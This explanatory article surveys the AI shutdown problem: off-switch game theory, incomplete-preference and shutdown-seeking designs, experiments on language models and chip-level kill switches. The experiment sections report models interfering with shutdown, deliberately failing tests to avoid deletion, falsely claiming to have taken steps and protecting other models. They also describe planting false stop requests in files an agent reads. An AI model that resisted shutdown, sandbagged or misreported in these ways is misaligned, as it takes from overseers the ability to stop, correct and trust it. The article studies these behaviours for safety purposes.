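Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The robot doesn't know which, but the human does. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. If the robot waits and the human always judges correctly, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 on average.

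The 2-point difference is the expected loss that the off switch prevents. In general, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is the expected gain from good actions (here 9) or the expected loss from bad ones (here 2), whichever is smaller. Neither amount can be negative, so if the human never errs, the robot never does better by disabling the switch. If the robot were certain that the action was good, waiting would have no advantage.

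Designers have a reason to keep the robot uncertain, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct. But it should be only as uncertain as the evidence warrants, or it will be of little use to its owner.

### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult in the car should not give the child an off switch, because the child pressing it would be almost no evidence of how well the car was driving.

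The example with the numbers shows how good the human's judgment has to be. Suppose the human errs with probability *e*, whether by stopping a good action or by allowing a bad one. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.1 × *e* × 20 = 9 − 11*e*.

This exceeds 7 only while *e* is below 2/11, or about 18 percent. A robot that is more confident in its action tolerates fewer human mistakes. If the chance of a bad action were 1 percent instead of 10, acting at once would be worth 9.7 and waiting would be worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*. The robot would then wait only if the human erred less than 2 percent of the time.

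The model does not include an intruder, but an intruder's press would resemble a human error because it isn't evidence that the action is bad. If an intruder presses the switch with probability *i* whatever the robot proposes, and the human makes no errors, waiting is worth 9 × (1 − *i*). Once *i* passes 2/9, or about 22 percent, the robot does better by disabling the switch. An attacker who caused enough false stops could therefore make a later, legitimate stop fail, much as nuisance alarms lead people to disable their smoke detectors.

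Later work has relaxed the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that five statistics determine the robot's choice. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model several kinds of limited human reasoning. They conclude that a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants, but that this uncertainty is not sufficient.

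*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice over many steps, and at each step the agent either acts or asks. Its reason to ask comes from the rewards it has learned, so that reason depends on training having gone well.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI may avoid shutdown when it and the human each know things the other doesn't, even if the human is perfectly rational and the AI shares the human's goals. For example, an agent may know from test results that a program is safe, but expect its operator, who hasn't seen the results, to stop it. In the paper's analysis, some measures that seem likely to help can make the problem worse.

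### Agents with mistaken beliefs

The robot in the off-switch game defers to the human because it believes the human knows better. Carey considers what happens if a programming error corrupts that belief. In his example, a risky action is worth 2 points half the time and −50 the other half, while a safe one is always worth 1. One agent in ten has a sign error that makes it count the loss as a gain. The faulty agent takes the risky action whatever anyone tells it, because it calculates that this action is always better.

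The disaster happens in 5 percent of cases and causes an average loss of 2.5 points, more than the possible gain of 2 points. Adding an off switch does not help if the faulty agent decides for itself whether to obey it.

Carey then considers an agent with a fixed rule that shuts it down on command, regardless of what it calculates. The human orders the safe action and shuts down any agent that disobeys, which yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 points on average. Carey therefore favors a design whose safety depends on one small, carefully verified module rather than on all of the agent's beliefs being correct. But the agent may know about the module and act so that nobody has a chance to give the command, in which case the losses return.

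This is a serious objection, because people need an off switch most when something else in the system has gone wrong. Soares and colleagues had made a similar point by describing an agent that knows it should maximize people's inner satisfaction but doesn't know what produces it. The agent would experiment to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

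Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left errors of this kind to future work. They also acknowledged that in their game the robot can learn what the human wants only from the off switch. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself. Holtman notes that agents that learn from correction also have reason to manipulate people into giving the corrections that raise their scores.

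### Agents with incomplete preferences

Thornley (2025) expects developers to try first to make agents that do what people want, and then to make agents averse to resisting shutdown. Both depend on complicated human preferences that training may fail to instill, so *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* proposes a simpler property as a third line of defense. The agent should have preferences only between "lives" of the same length, meaning sequences of events that end in shutdown at the same time. It should have no preference between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they are, and should choose between them at random.

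This makes the agent's preferences incomplete. People can have incomplete preferences too. Someone may have no preference between pistachio ice cream and mint, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No set of scores can represent these preferences, because pistachio would need the same score as both mint flavors, whose scores must differ. The earlier theorems assume that an agent can rank all its options, so they don't apply to this agent.

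Real agents rarely know how long a life their choices will give them, since they can't be sure when someone will stop them. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, his agent handles this uncertainty by ignoring how its actions change the odds of shutdown. Suppose the agent can either just do its work, which is worth 4 points in a short life and 6 in a long one, or give up 1 point to disable its off switch, which leaves 3 or 5 points but raises the chance of a long life from 10 to 90 percent.

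An ordinary agent weights the value of each outcome by its probability. It scores leaving the switch alone at 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.2 and disabling it at 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.8, so it disables the switch. Thornley's agent leaves out the probabilities and scores the same options at 4 + 6 = 10 and 3 + 5 = 8, so it leaves the switch alone and continues its work.

Philosophers have objected that a trader could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences by offering it a series of swaps, after which it has paid for something it could have had for free. The agent might then fill in the missing preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that it can instead protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but for engineering purposes it only has to be possible.

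Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, each with a button that postponed shutdown. An agent received less reward each time it repeated a run length, and it couldn't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy was to choose the length at random. On new grids, two types of agent scored 0.75 and 0.77 for randomness, where 1 means choosing each length equally often. They also collected a larger share of the coins available in the run length they chose than conventionally trained agents did, by 11 and 18 percent. A language model that answered written versions of the puzzle scored 0.96 for randomness.

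Choosing at random in a puzzle is still far from leaving a real off switch alone. Cullen and colleagues call experiments in larger, more realistic environments a priority for future work.

The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that this design makes the agent less useful. He describes a grid where the agent can collect one coin in a short game, or press a button for extra time and collect two. Thornley's agent presses the button half the time, and would still press it only half the time if the longer game offered a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues count this agent as fully useful because they compare its result only with the best possible for the game length it chose, though they acknowledge that this differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. The objection is weaker outside such puzzles, because there the agent can't simply choose how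 long it will run, but an agent that ignores a real chance to finish important work will sometimes disappoint its owner.

The design also seems to share the main weakness of utility indifference. An agent that won't give up any reward to avoid shutdown won't give up any to maintain its switch either, and for the same reason it would dismantle the switch for a small gain in reward. But it would have no reason to give up reward to hide the damage, so operators could catch it by testing the switch regularly. Thornley aims only for agents that allow shutdown, not for all of corrigibility.

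*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this approach with the off-switch game. Its robot is uncertain about what a human wants. The human sends it a message about those wants, which includes the wish to shut it down. The robot must keep its ranking of tasks independent of its ranking of running and stopping.

### Agents that seek shutdown

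In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving an agent a single final goal of being shut down. Unless prevented, such an agent would switch itself off immediately. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent of this kind, from an earlier mathematical model, as fairly safe but not very useful. Goldstein and Robinson would make theirs useful by preventing it from shutting itself down until it had done some work.

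For example, developers who feared that an agent might learn to hack could give it the goal of being shut down, lock its shutdown button in a safe that opens with a cryptographic code, and offer access in return for completed tasks. If the agent learned to break the code first, it would use that skill to switch itself off rather than attack anyone, so the goal would work as a tripwire for hacking ability. Shutdown is also easier to define than human welfare, and an agent that has shut down can't keep gathering resources to make sure of its success.

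Training might still go wrong. An agent rewarded for pressing its shutdown button might come to value the press itself, and then disconnect the button so it could keep pressing it without shutting down.

The main risk is that an agent that wants to be switched off may manipulate people into doing it by deceiving, annoying or frightening them. Goldstein and Robinson answer that developers can learn from the resulting shutdown what to correct in the next version. If an agent that was supposed to draw cute animals produced disturbing pictures instead, developers could respond with a slow shutdown that left it barely running for a while, so that it gained less by misbehaving than by doing its job.

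That answer is reasonable for an agent that draws animals in a laboratory. It is much weaker for one that controls a power plant, where the first successful threat might itself be the disaster. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that developers could use shutdown-seeking agents for testing and give the released versions other goals, but those versions would lack the tripwire.

The proposal also creates a security risk because the developers reward the agent with access to its shutdown button. An intruder who gained control of the button could offer the agent the same reward for different work.

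### Whether agents would resist in the first place

Thorstad doubts that the theorems show a great danger. A dog that has picked up something disgusting prefers to eat it, he writes, but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once asked. The request is a sign that something is wrong, and an agent that cares about human wishes has a further reason to comply. Thornley's first theorem assumes that an agent gives no weight to tampering with the button as such, which would not hold for an agent that cares about obeying requests.

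Other theorems suggest that most goals an agent could have would lead it to avoid shutdown. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) replies that counting possible goals reveals little about how a particular agent will behave. Developers don't pick an agent's goals at random, and what an agent learns in training carries over to new situations. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* he adds that an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one.

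Thorstad is right that the theorems give no estimate of how often real agents would resist, a question that experiments with language models have begun to address. But his conditional preferences help only if training has made the agent care about requests, and something like that has failed in Carey's faulty agents. Thorstad is also concerned mainly with whether an agent would cause a catastrophe after people had begged it to stop, but a company also needs the switch to work when its agent is deleting the wrong database.

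### When a thief presses the button

Soares and colleagues require an agent to shut down when anyone presses the button. An agent that met all five of their requirements would stop for a thief, just as the Polish trains braked for a prankster's radio. Utility indifference and incomplete preferences don't solve this problem, since both remove the agent's reasons to resist any press, including a malicious one.

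The robot in the off-switch game could do better, because it treats a press as evidence of what its owner wants. If it knew that a thief had pressed the switch, it could rightly carry on. But it would then be judging whose presses count, and a faulty robot could mistake its owner for a thief. Even a sound agent needs a way to tell an owner from a thief. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that when agents can't check who sent a request, reducing failed stops increases false ones. Carey's small module could do the checking instead of the agent, but it would refuse an owner who had lost the key.

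## Experiments on whether language models accept shutdown

Since 2025, researchers have used staged tasks to measure how often language models resist shutdown. Some leading 2025 models interfered with their own shutdown in about nine out of ten trials. Most of them allowed it once their instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. Researchers disagree about what this means.

### Palisade's math problems

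The best-known study comes from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit. As Thorstad describes the task in his review of the shutdown problem, they gave thirteen models a series of math problems, which each model had to request one at a time. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next request would shut it down. It could make the request anyway and leave the work unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown and carry on.

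When not instructed to allow a shutdown, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 interfered with it in 88 to 95 percent of trials. Palisade ran 1,000 trials per condition, according to BlueDot, an organization that runs AI safety training projects.

When Palisade then put a sentence in the user's message telling the model to allow shutdown, interference fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 percent when the message specified that this applied even if the task was unfinished. It fell to 2 percent only when the message said that allowing shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

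The placement of the instruction mattered too. Developers can put standing instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message. BlueDot notes that models interfered more when the instruction to allow shutdown was there than when it was in the user's message. This is worrying because a company would normally put such a rule in the system prompt. Placement may also explain why published figures for Grok 4 conflict. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter wording raised the model's interference rate from 93 to 97 percent, while Thorstad's figures, which are for instructions in the user's message, show a steep fall.

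Palisade also told some models that they would never run again after a shutdown. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the effect as a modest increase in interference among models that already interfered.

### The objection from ambiguous instructions

In July 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a less alarming explanation of Palisade's early results. The user had asked the model to solve all the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would keep it from finishing, without saying which mattered more, so a model that kept working might have guessed wrong about the user's priority.

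The researchers built a similar test and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times for each wording of the instructions. They were stricter than Palisade, counting anything but immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only looked around first. With no advance instruction about shutdown, Gemini complied at once in 7 percent of runs. This rose to 84 percent when the instructions warned that a shutdown might come and that the model must allow it. When they also said that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply, the figure was 100 percent, even after the researchers added that a newer model would replace Gemini and that Gemini would be wiped. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run with the clarified instructions.

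Gemini's written reasoning suggested that another source of confusion was whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. This question appeared in the reasoning for a third of the failures without an advance warning and 89 percent of the much rarer failures that followed one.

Palisade replied that ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation", according to a Guardian report quoted on Slashdot, because its later work had tried to remove the ambiguity and some models still interfered with shutdown. The DeepMind researchers tested Palisade's clearer wording and found that it worked less well than their own. The two groups disagree partly about how clear an instruction has to be. Most people would understand Palisade's request to allow shutdown even if the task was unfinished, so it was not very ambiguous. But a few added words changed the model's behavior so much that the test is a poor way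 to detect a fixed goal of self-preservation.

### What each explanation predicts

ScienceAlert reports that Palisade considers a drive to complete the assigned task a more likely explanation than a drive to survive. The three explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Instructions clearly put shutdown first | The task is already finished | Shutdown is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instructions | No interference | No interference | No change |
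| Drive to finish the task | Less interference, but perhaps some | No interference | No change |
| Drive to survive | Perhaps some interference | Interference continues | More interference |

In one test, the DeepMind researchers asked for a shutdown only after the models had submitted their answers. All three models complied every time, which counts against a strong drive to survive. Grok 4 persisted even when its instructions were fairly clear, which fits a drive to finish the task better than confusion over ambiguous instructions.

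The evidence on permanent shutdown is harder to interpret. Palisade found that the threat of it had a modest effect, while DeepMind found no effect. But DeepMind combined the threat with its clearest instructions, which had already eliminated interference, so the test could have missed a weak preference for survival.

Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz gave seven models a task that would lead to the shutdown of another AI model, and all seven disobeyed to protect it. The explanations above do not easily cover this result, because the seven models were not at risk themselves and protecting the other model meant failing the task.

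### How much a perfect score proves

A participant in a BlueDot project repeated Palisade's and DeepMind's experiments on o4-mini in December 2025. When the system prompt instructed the model to allow shutdown, it interfered in about 15 percent of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 percent of Palisade's 1,000 runs. With wording based on DeepMind's, the model never interfered in 100 runs.

A model that never interferes with shutdown in a test may still do so in rare cases. If it interferes with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no interference in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 3 percent and *n* = 100, this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The replication therefore can't rule out a true rate of nearly 3 percent, and even 1,000 runs without interference are compatible with a rate of about 0.3 percent. At that rate, a company that sent a million stop requests could see about 3,000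 fail.

### Stop requests in the middle of real work

By 2026 researchers were testing shutdown in more varied settings. Biyani and colleagues took records of AI agents doing programming work, cut them off partway, inserted a request to stop and let a model respond. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or have the request's digital signature checked first. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, one of them made up of real developers' conversations. With seven models, six wordings of the request and ten stopping points, they ran 63,000 tests.

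With the signature check available, the models failed to stop in 0.8 percent of tests on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6 percent on the other and 1.4 percent on the real conversations. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on the benchmark tasks without the check. In another, they hid a false stop request in a file or query result that the agent would read while working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, the benchmark with the most failures.

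| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a hidden false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

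Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of genuine shutdown requests when it could not check them and almost none when it could. That looks more like caution about forged messages than an attempt to keep running. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, seldom ignored a genuine request, but an outsider who could plant text in its files could usually stop it.

In the real conversations, 61 percent of the failures came after the signature check had confirmed that the request was genuine. The models often gave unfinished work as the reason. When warned that an agent had used 95 percent of its budget and must stop at once, they sometimes misread the order as a reason to hurry. Kimi K3, for example, wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

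Failures were also easy to miss. In 77 percent of the failures without the check, the model continued the task without refusing or asking for more time.

### Decisions that affect the agent itself

Zhang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested a wider range of situations in November 2026. In each of 142 scenarios, a simulated person presented an agent with a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown, report its own fault or hand its work to a replacement. The researchers counted any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse the agent's shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the reason.

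Across 15 models, agents did this in 26 percent of 6,944 episodes, and in 70 percent of those cases the step that the person needed never happened. The rates ranged from 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64 percent for its older Gemini 3.1 Pro. They can't be compared with Palisade's because they include agents that protested and then complied. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61 percent, but in 43 percent of its cases it handed the decision back to the person, which the researchers admit can be reasonable.

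Agents showed an average amount of resistance to requests to accept shutdown. They resisted most, in 69 percent of episodes, when asked to give up access or computing power. An operator who tries to limit a misbehaving agent before shutting it down may therefore meet more resistance to the limits than to the shutdown.

The experiment also gives better evidence on motives than the math problems did. In a set of otherwise matching scenarios, resistance blocked permanent deletion in 24 percent of episodes and a restricted mode in 12 percent. Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24 percent of episodes when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5 percent when the score had no consequences. The test was the same in both cases, so ambiguity can't explain that difference.

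Other comparisons are evidence against a survival motive. A coding agent told to uninstall itself and erase its memory resisted in 10 percent of episodes, but in 54 percent when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. In a cost-cutting exercise, agents protected an ordinary software tool at least as often as themselves. A general reluctance to destroy something useful would explain both results, and perhaps also why the Berkeley and Santa Cruz researchers saw models protect other models.

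The agents' statements did not reliably match their actions. In 35 percent of the cases of resistance, the agent promised to take the step but never did, and in another 9 percent it falsely reported that it had.

### Which results describe current models

Palisade's and DeepMind's percentages describe models from 2025 that their developers have since replaced. Most of the figures from Biyani and colleagues are also out of date, although the study is only two months old. Anthropic has replaced Fable 5 with later versions, most recently on November 9, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI has also replaced GPT-5.6-Sol, and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17.

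The Carnegie Mellon study tested the most recent models, including Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, which both had low rates of resistance. When Opus 5.5 resisted, it argued openly or stalled, and the researchers recorded no case in which it hid what it was doing or acted directly against the shutdown. But Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model with the same version number, had the second-highest rate of all, so newer models do not necessarily have low rates.

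System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, cover related behavior. The alignment chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on obeying restrictions and respecting warnings, but none devoted to shutdown. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, but this overall rating doesn't show how often the model would ignore a request to stop.

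### Staged tasks and real use

A rate from a staged task applies to the situation the researchers built. If a model interferes in 90 percent of trials but a similar conflict arises in only one real session in 10,000, it would interfere in about 9 of every 100,000 sessions. Nobody has good figures for how often such conflicts arise. In another article, Fortune (2026) reported that Google DeepMind researchers studied tests whose prompts stress the importance of the model's goal. Without that language, sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared. Businesses almost never use such language in their own prompts.

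Staged tests can also make models look safer than they are. Biyani and colleagues measured what a model does after it receives a shutdown request, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. They also gave the models ordinary tasks, and an agent pursuing an unwanted goal it learned in training might resist more. Thorstad points out that Palisade's task involved no significant harm, so we can't tell from the results what a model would do in a catastrophe.

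A model that recognizes a test may behave differently. Anthropic said it withheld full results from one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often remarked that it was being tested, and the company did not trust the results to reflect real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, where evidence from inside the model linked awareness of a test to an actual choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema argues that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behavior.

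A model that suspects it is being tested might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or interfere because it takes the shutdown notice for a puzzle, as Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to. Zhang and colleagues found that telling agents they were in an evaluation lowered resistance only slightly, from 68 to 60 percent. Two models that described nearly every episode as a test in their reasoning still resisted in 29 and 48 percent of episodes.

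More realistic tests should help. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The estimates averaged about 95 percent or more for benchmark transcripts and 79 percent for those built from real conversations, close to the 81 percent for genuine use.

### Stopping an agent without its agreement

Palisade and its critics can agree that a shutdown mechanism should not depend on the cooperation of the system being stopped. If models interfere with shutdown because of a drive to finish tasks, nobody yet knows how to train that drive away reliably. If the cause is ambiguous instructions, operators would have to find the right wording in advance for every situation, and a sentence that works on GPT-5 may fail on Grok 4.

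In Palisade's task, the model could access the mechanism meant to shut it down. Security software has the same weakness when an intruder controls the computer it runs on. An operator can instead halt the agent's process or its whole machine from outside, through an account the agent can't use. This control has to be well separated from the agent, because a capable agent may escape its assigned environment, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026.

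Asking the agent to stop before forcing it to is still worthwhile, since an abrupt halt can leave a database half changed or destroy the only copy of someone's notes. The operator could send a signed request, give the agent a minute to save its work, and then shut it down regardless of its reply. The agent must not be able to extend that time. The operator should also check from outside the agent that the process has ended, since an agent may report a step it never took.

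## Off switches built into AI chips

An operator can stop an uncooperative AI agent by halting the computer it runs on, but only if someone knows where that computer is and can reach it. Some researchers therefore propose building the off switch into the processor. The chip would run only with a valid permission, and each permission would expire, so even a stolen chip in an unknown building would eventually stop.

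### How an expiring permission works

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes such a switch for AI accelerators, the processors that do most of the computing for large AI models. It follows the keep-alive principle because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown place. The design exists only on paper. It would work like this:

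1. The chip generates a large random number, and its owner passes the number to an authorizer, such as a national regulator.
2. If the authorizer agrees that the chip may keep running, it signs a permission for that number and sends it back.
3. The chip checks the permission and, if it is valid, adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance, and the chip stops working when none is left.

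The authorizer creates its digital signature with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key, as devices infected with Mozi did. Petrie would put the public key in the chip's circuits, so the chip would contain no secret for a thief to extract. The chip generates a new random number each time, so an owner can't reuse an old permission.

Petrie proposes putting thousands of small security blocks on each chip, so that attackers can't get past the protection by defeating a single check. Each block would control a necessary step, such as routing data to the left or right. To use the chip without permission, attackers would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100 chip.

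Identical blocks would share the weakness of the redundant processors in the Triton attack, so Petrie would mix several types of block, some with different kinds of cryptography and some with none. The main goal is to stop a secret project with about a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Keeping out a government that has the chips in its own laboratories is a more ambitious goal.

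### A chip with a 30-day permission

Petrie's allowance counts operations, but an example is easier to follow in days. Suppose each permission lasts 30 days from when the authorizer signs it and replaces the previous one. The owner requests a renewal five days before the permission expires. A chip receives its first permission on day 0.

If all goes well, the owner requests a renewal on day 25 and gets a permission that lasts until day 55. The chip works without interruption, so there is no false stop or failed stop.

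Suppose that on day 35 a regulator orders the chip to stop. The authorizer can't take back the permission it has already signed. It can only reject the next request, on day 50, so the chip runs until day 55 and the stop order fails for 20 days. The delay would have been 30 days if the order had come just after a renewal and five days if it had come just before one.

A server outage can halt a chip that nobody wants to stop. If the authorizer's server breaks down on day 48, the chip's request on day 50 gets no reply. The chip keeps running if engineers repair the server by day 55. Otherwise, it halts that day, which is a false stop. An attacker could cause the same halt by blocking the connection.

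In a large group of chips with evenly spread renewal dates, none would stop in the first five days of an outage. After that, 4 percent would stop each day until all were down after 30 days. A power cut during the outage would be worse, because Petrie's chips start with no allowance each time they power on. They would stay idle until the server worked again, however recently they had renewed. As a fallback, Petrie suggests sending permissions by satellite or carrying them to the data center on a storage device.

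A stolen signing key can make a stop fail. Suppose a thief copies the key and the regulator then orders a stop on day 35. The authorizer rejects the owner's request for a new permission on day 50, but the owner buys a forged one from the thief. The chip accepts the forgery because its signature is valid, and the chip can keep running as long as the thief keeps signing permissions. The authorizer can't make existing chips reject the stolen key because the matching public key is built into their circuits. Petrie would use different keys for different batches of chips, so one theft would affect only some of them.

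The thief could not use this key to halt a chip, because it is used only to sign permissions to run. But someone who destroyed every copy of the key would eventually cause all the chips that depended on it to stop permanently. Petrie therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each backup is another copy that a thief could steal.

### How long a permission should last

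Mark Nitzberg suggests requiring a chip to receive a message every minute, which is a permission that expires very quickly. The table compares this with longer permissions, assuming that the chip always requests a renewal when a sixth of the time is left.

| Permission lasts | Longest delay after a stop order | Outage that every chip survives |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 5 days |
| 1 day | 1 day | 4 hours |
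| 1 minute | 1 minute | 10 seconds |

Renewing permission early does not avoid this trade-off between stopping quickly and surviving an outage. A chip that renewed its 30-day permission every day would survive any outage of up to 29 days, but it would also run for at least 29 days after a stop order. The chip can't distinguish a refusal from a broken connection, because no permission arrives in either case, so after a stop order it will run for at least as long as the longest outage it is sure to survive.

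Very short-lived permissions would also make the signing key harder to protect. Petrie's calculations assume two permissions a day for each security block, and one a minute would be 720 times as many. The authorizer would have to sign all of them around the clock, so the key would always be in use on computers with some connection to the outside. An authorizer that signed once a month could keep its key offline most of the time.

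A chip could also halt when it receives a signed stop message. The regulator could then stop most chips within seconds, and the 30-day limit would stop any that never received the message. But anyone who stole the key used to sign these messages could halt every chip at once, which is the danger Anderson and Fuloria saw in smart electricity meters.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia argued in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that its processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." It called such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because they would create a single point of failure. It listed CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems among the equipment that uses its chips, where an unwarranted shutdown could endanger people. Nvidia argued that companies can repair most security flaws, but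 that a kill switch in the hardware would be a flaw the owner could never remove.

Nvidia pointed to the precedent of the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but let the government access them through key escrow, a system for storing copies of the encryption keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and according to Nvidia, the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence.

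The comparison with Clipper is only partial, because a thief with Clipper's keys could have read people's messages, whereas stealing Petrie's signing key would not reveal what a chip was computing. But both schemes make a great many devices depend on a few keys, and the thousands of security blocks on a chip don't protect a key kept in an office.

Nvidia also compared a chip kill switch to a car whose dealership keeps a remote control for the parking brake. That remote control closely resembles the device that a former dealership employee misused in Austin.

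Nvidia had a commercial reason to deny emphatically that its chips contain backdoors or kill switches. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that a Chinese regulator had just summoned the company over alleged security risks in its AI chips. Kicevski reports in *Nvidia Firmly Denies Any Secret Backdoors or Kill Switches in Its GPUs* (2025) that the regulator was the Cyberspace Administration and that its questions concerned the H20, a processor on which the United States had recently lifted export restrictions. A foreign customer can't easily verify Nvidia's denial, and would have good reason to buy chips elsewhere if American law required an off switch and American officials controlled it.

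### How supporters respond

An off switch does not have to be secret, so it can avoid Nvidia's objection that there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor. Petrie has published the design of this one and recommends that auditors check the final layout, then take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorized changes. This openness would help ease China's suspicion of hidden functions, but it would not protect against a stolen key.

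Petrie would protect the key by dividing control of it among several independent parties, who would have to cooperate to sign a permission. If any three of five regulators could sign, a thief would have to steal from three of them, and the chips would stop only if three refused or were unavailable. If all five had to sign, theft would be harder, but any one of them could halt every chip by refusing or by losing its connection. Because the signers approve continued operation, a missing signer can cause a stop, whereas a missing second approver at a company like Stryker would prevent one.

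Supporters can also leave much of the control with the chip's owner. In Petrie's design, the owner carries messages between the chip and the authorizer, so the authorizer needs no login or direct connection to the chip. About 10 kilobytes of random numbers still have to leave the data center, and Petrie concedes that operators of isolated sites may worry about secret data leaving with them. The owner also can't overrule a refusal from the authorizer, a restriction that is essential to the switch and that Nvidia objects to.

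Another response is to locate chips with software that can't shut them down. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, supports software that estimates a chip's location to within about 50 miles by measuring how long a signal takes to travel to the chip and back. Signals in optical fiber cover roughly 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond can be at most 100 kilometers away. An owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away but can't make the signal go faster. The group says the software would be open to inspection and under the owner's control, and would be neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. It cites Nvidia's statement that software features under the user's control are not hardware backdoors.

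The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law doubts that limited functions are safe. It warns that manufacturers would sell the same chips to the American government and military, so a flaw in the mechanism could reveal where those chips are or let attackers disable them. Any location check carries the risk of revealing a chip's location. The risk that attackers could disable the chip depends on how well designers separate the check from the rest of the chip. Software that only answers a timing signal should be easier to separate than a switch that controls every important circuit.

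### Chip security in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress was close to requiring location checks on exported AI chips, but not a way to disable them remotely. The main bill is the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025 to curb smuggling to China. A House committee passed it 42–0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from its sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga.

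In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a version of the bill to the annual defense bill. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism that can reliably verify whether an exported chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Regular inspections, a company's certification that it still has all its chips, or location signals could qualify. The requirement would cover only chips for AI data centers outside the United States.

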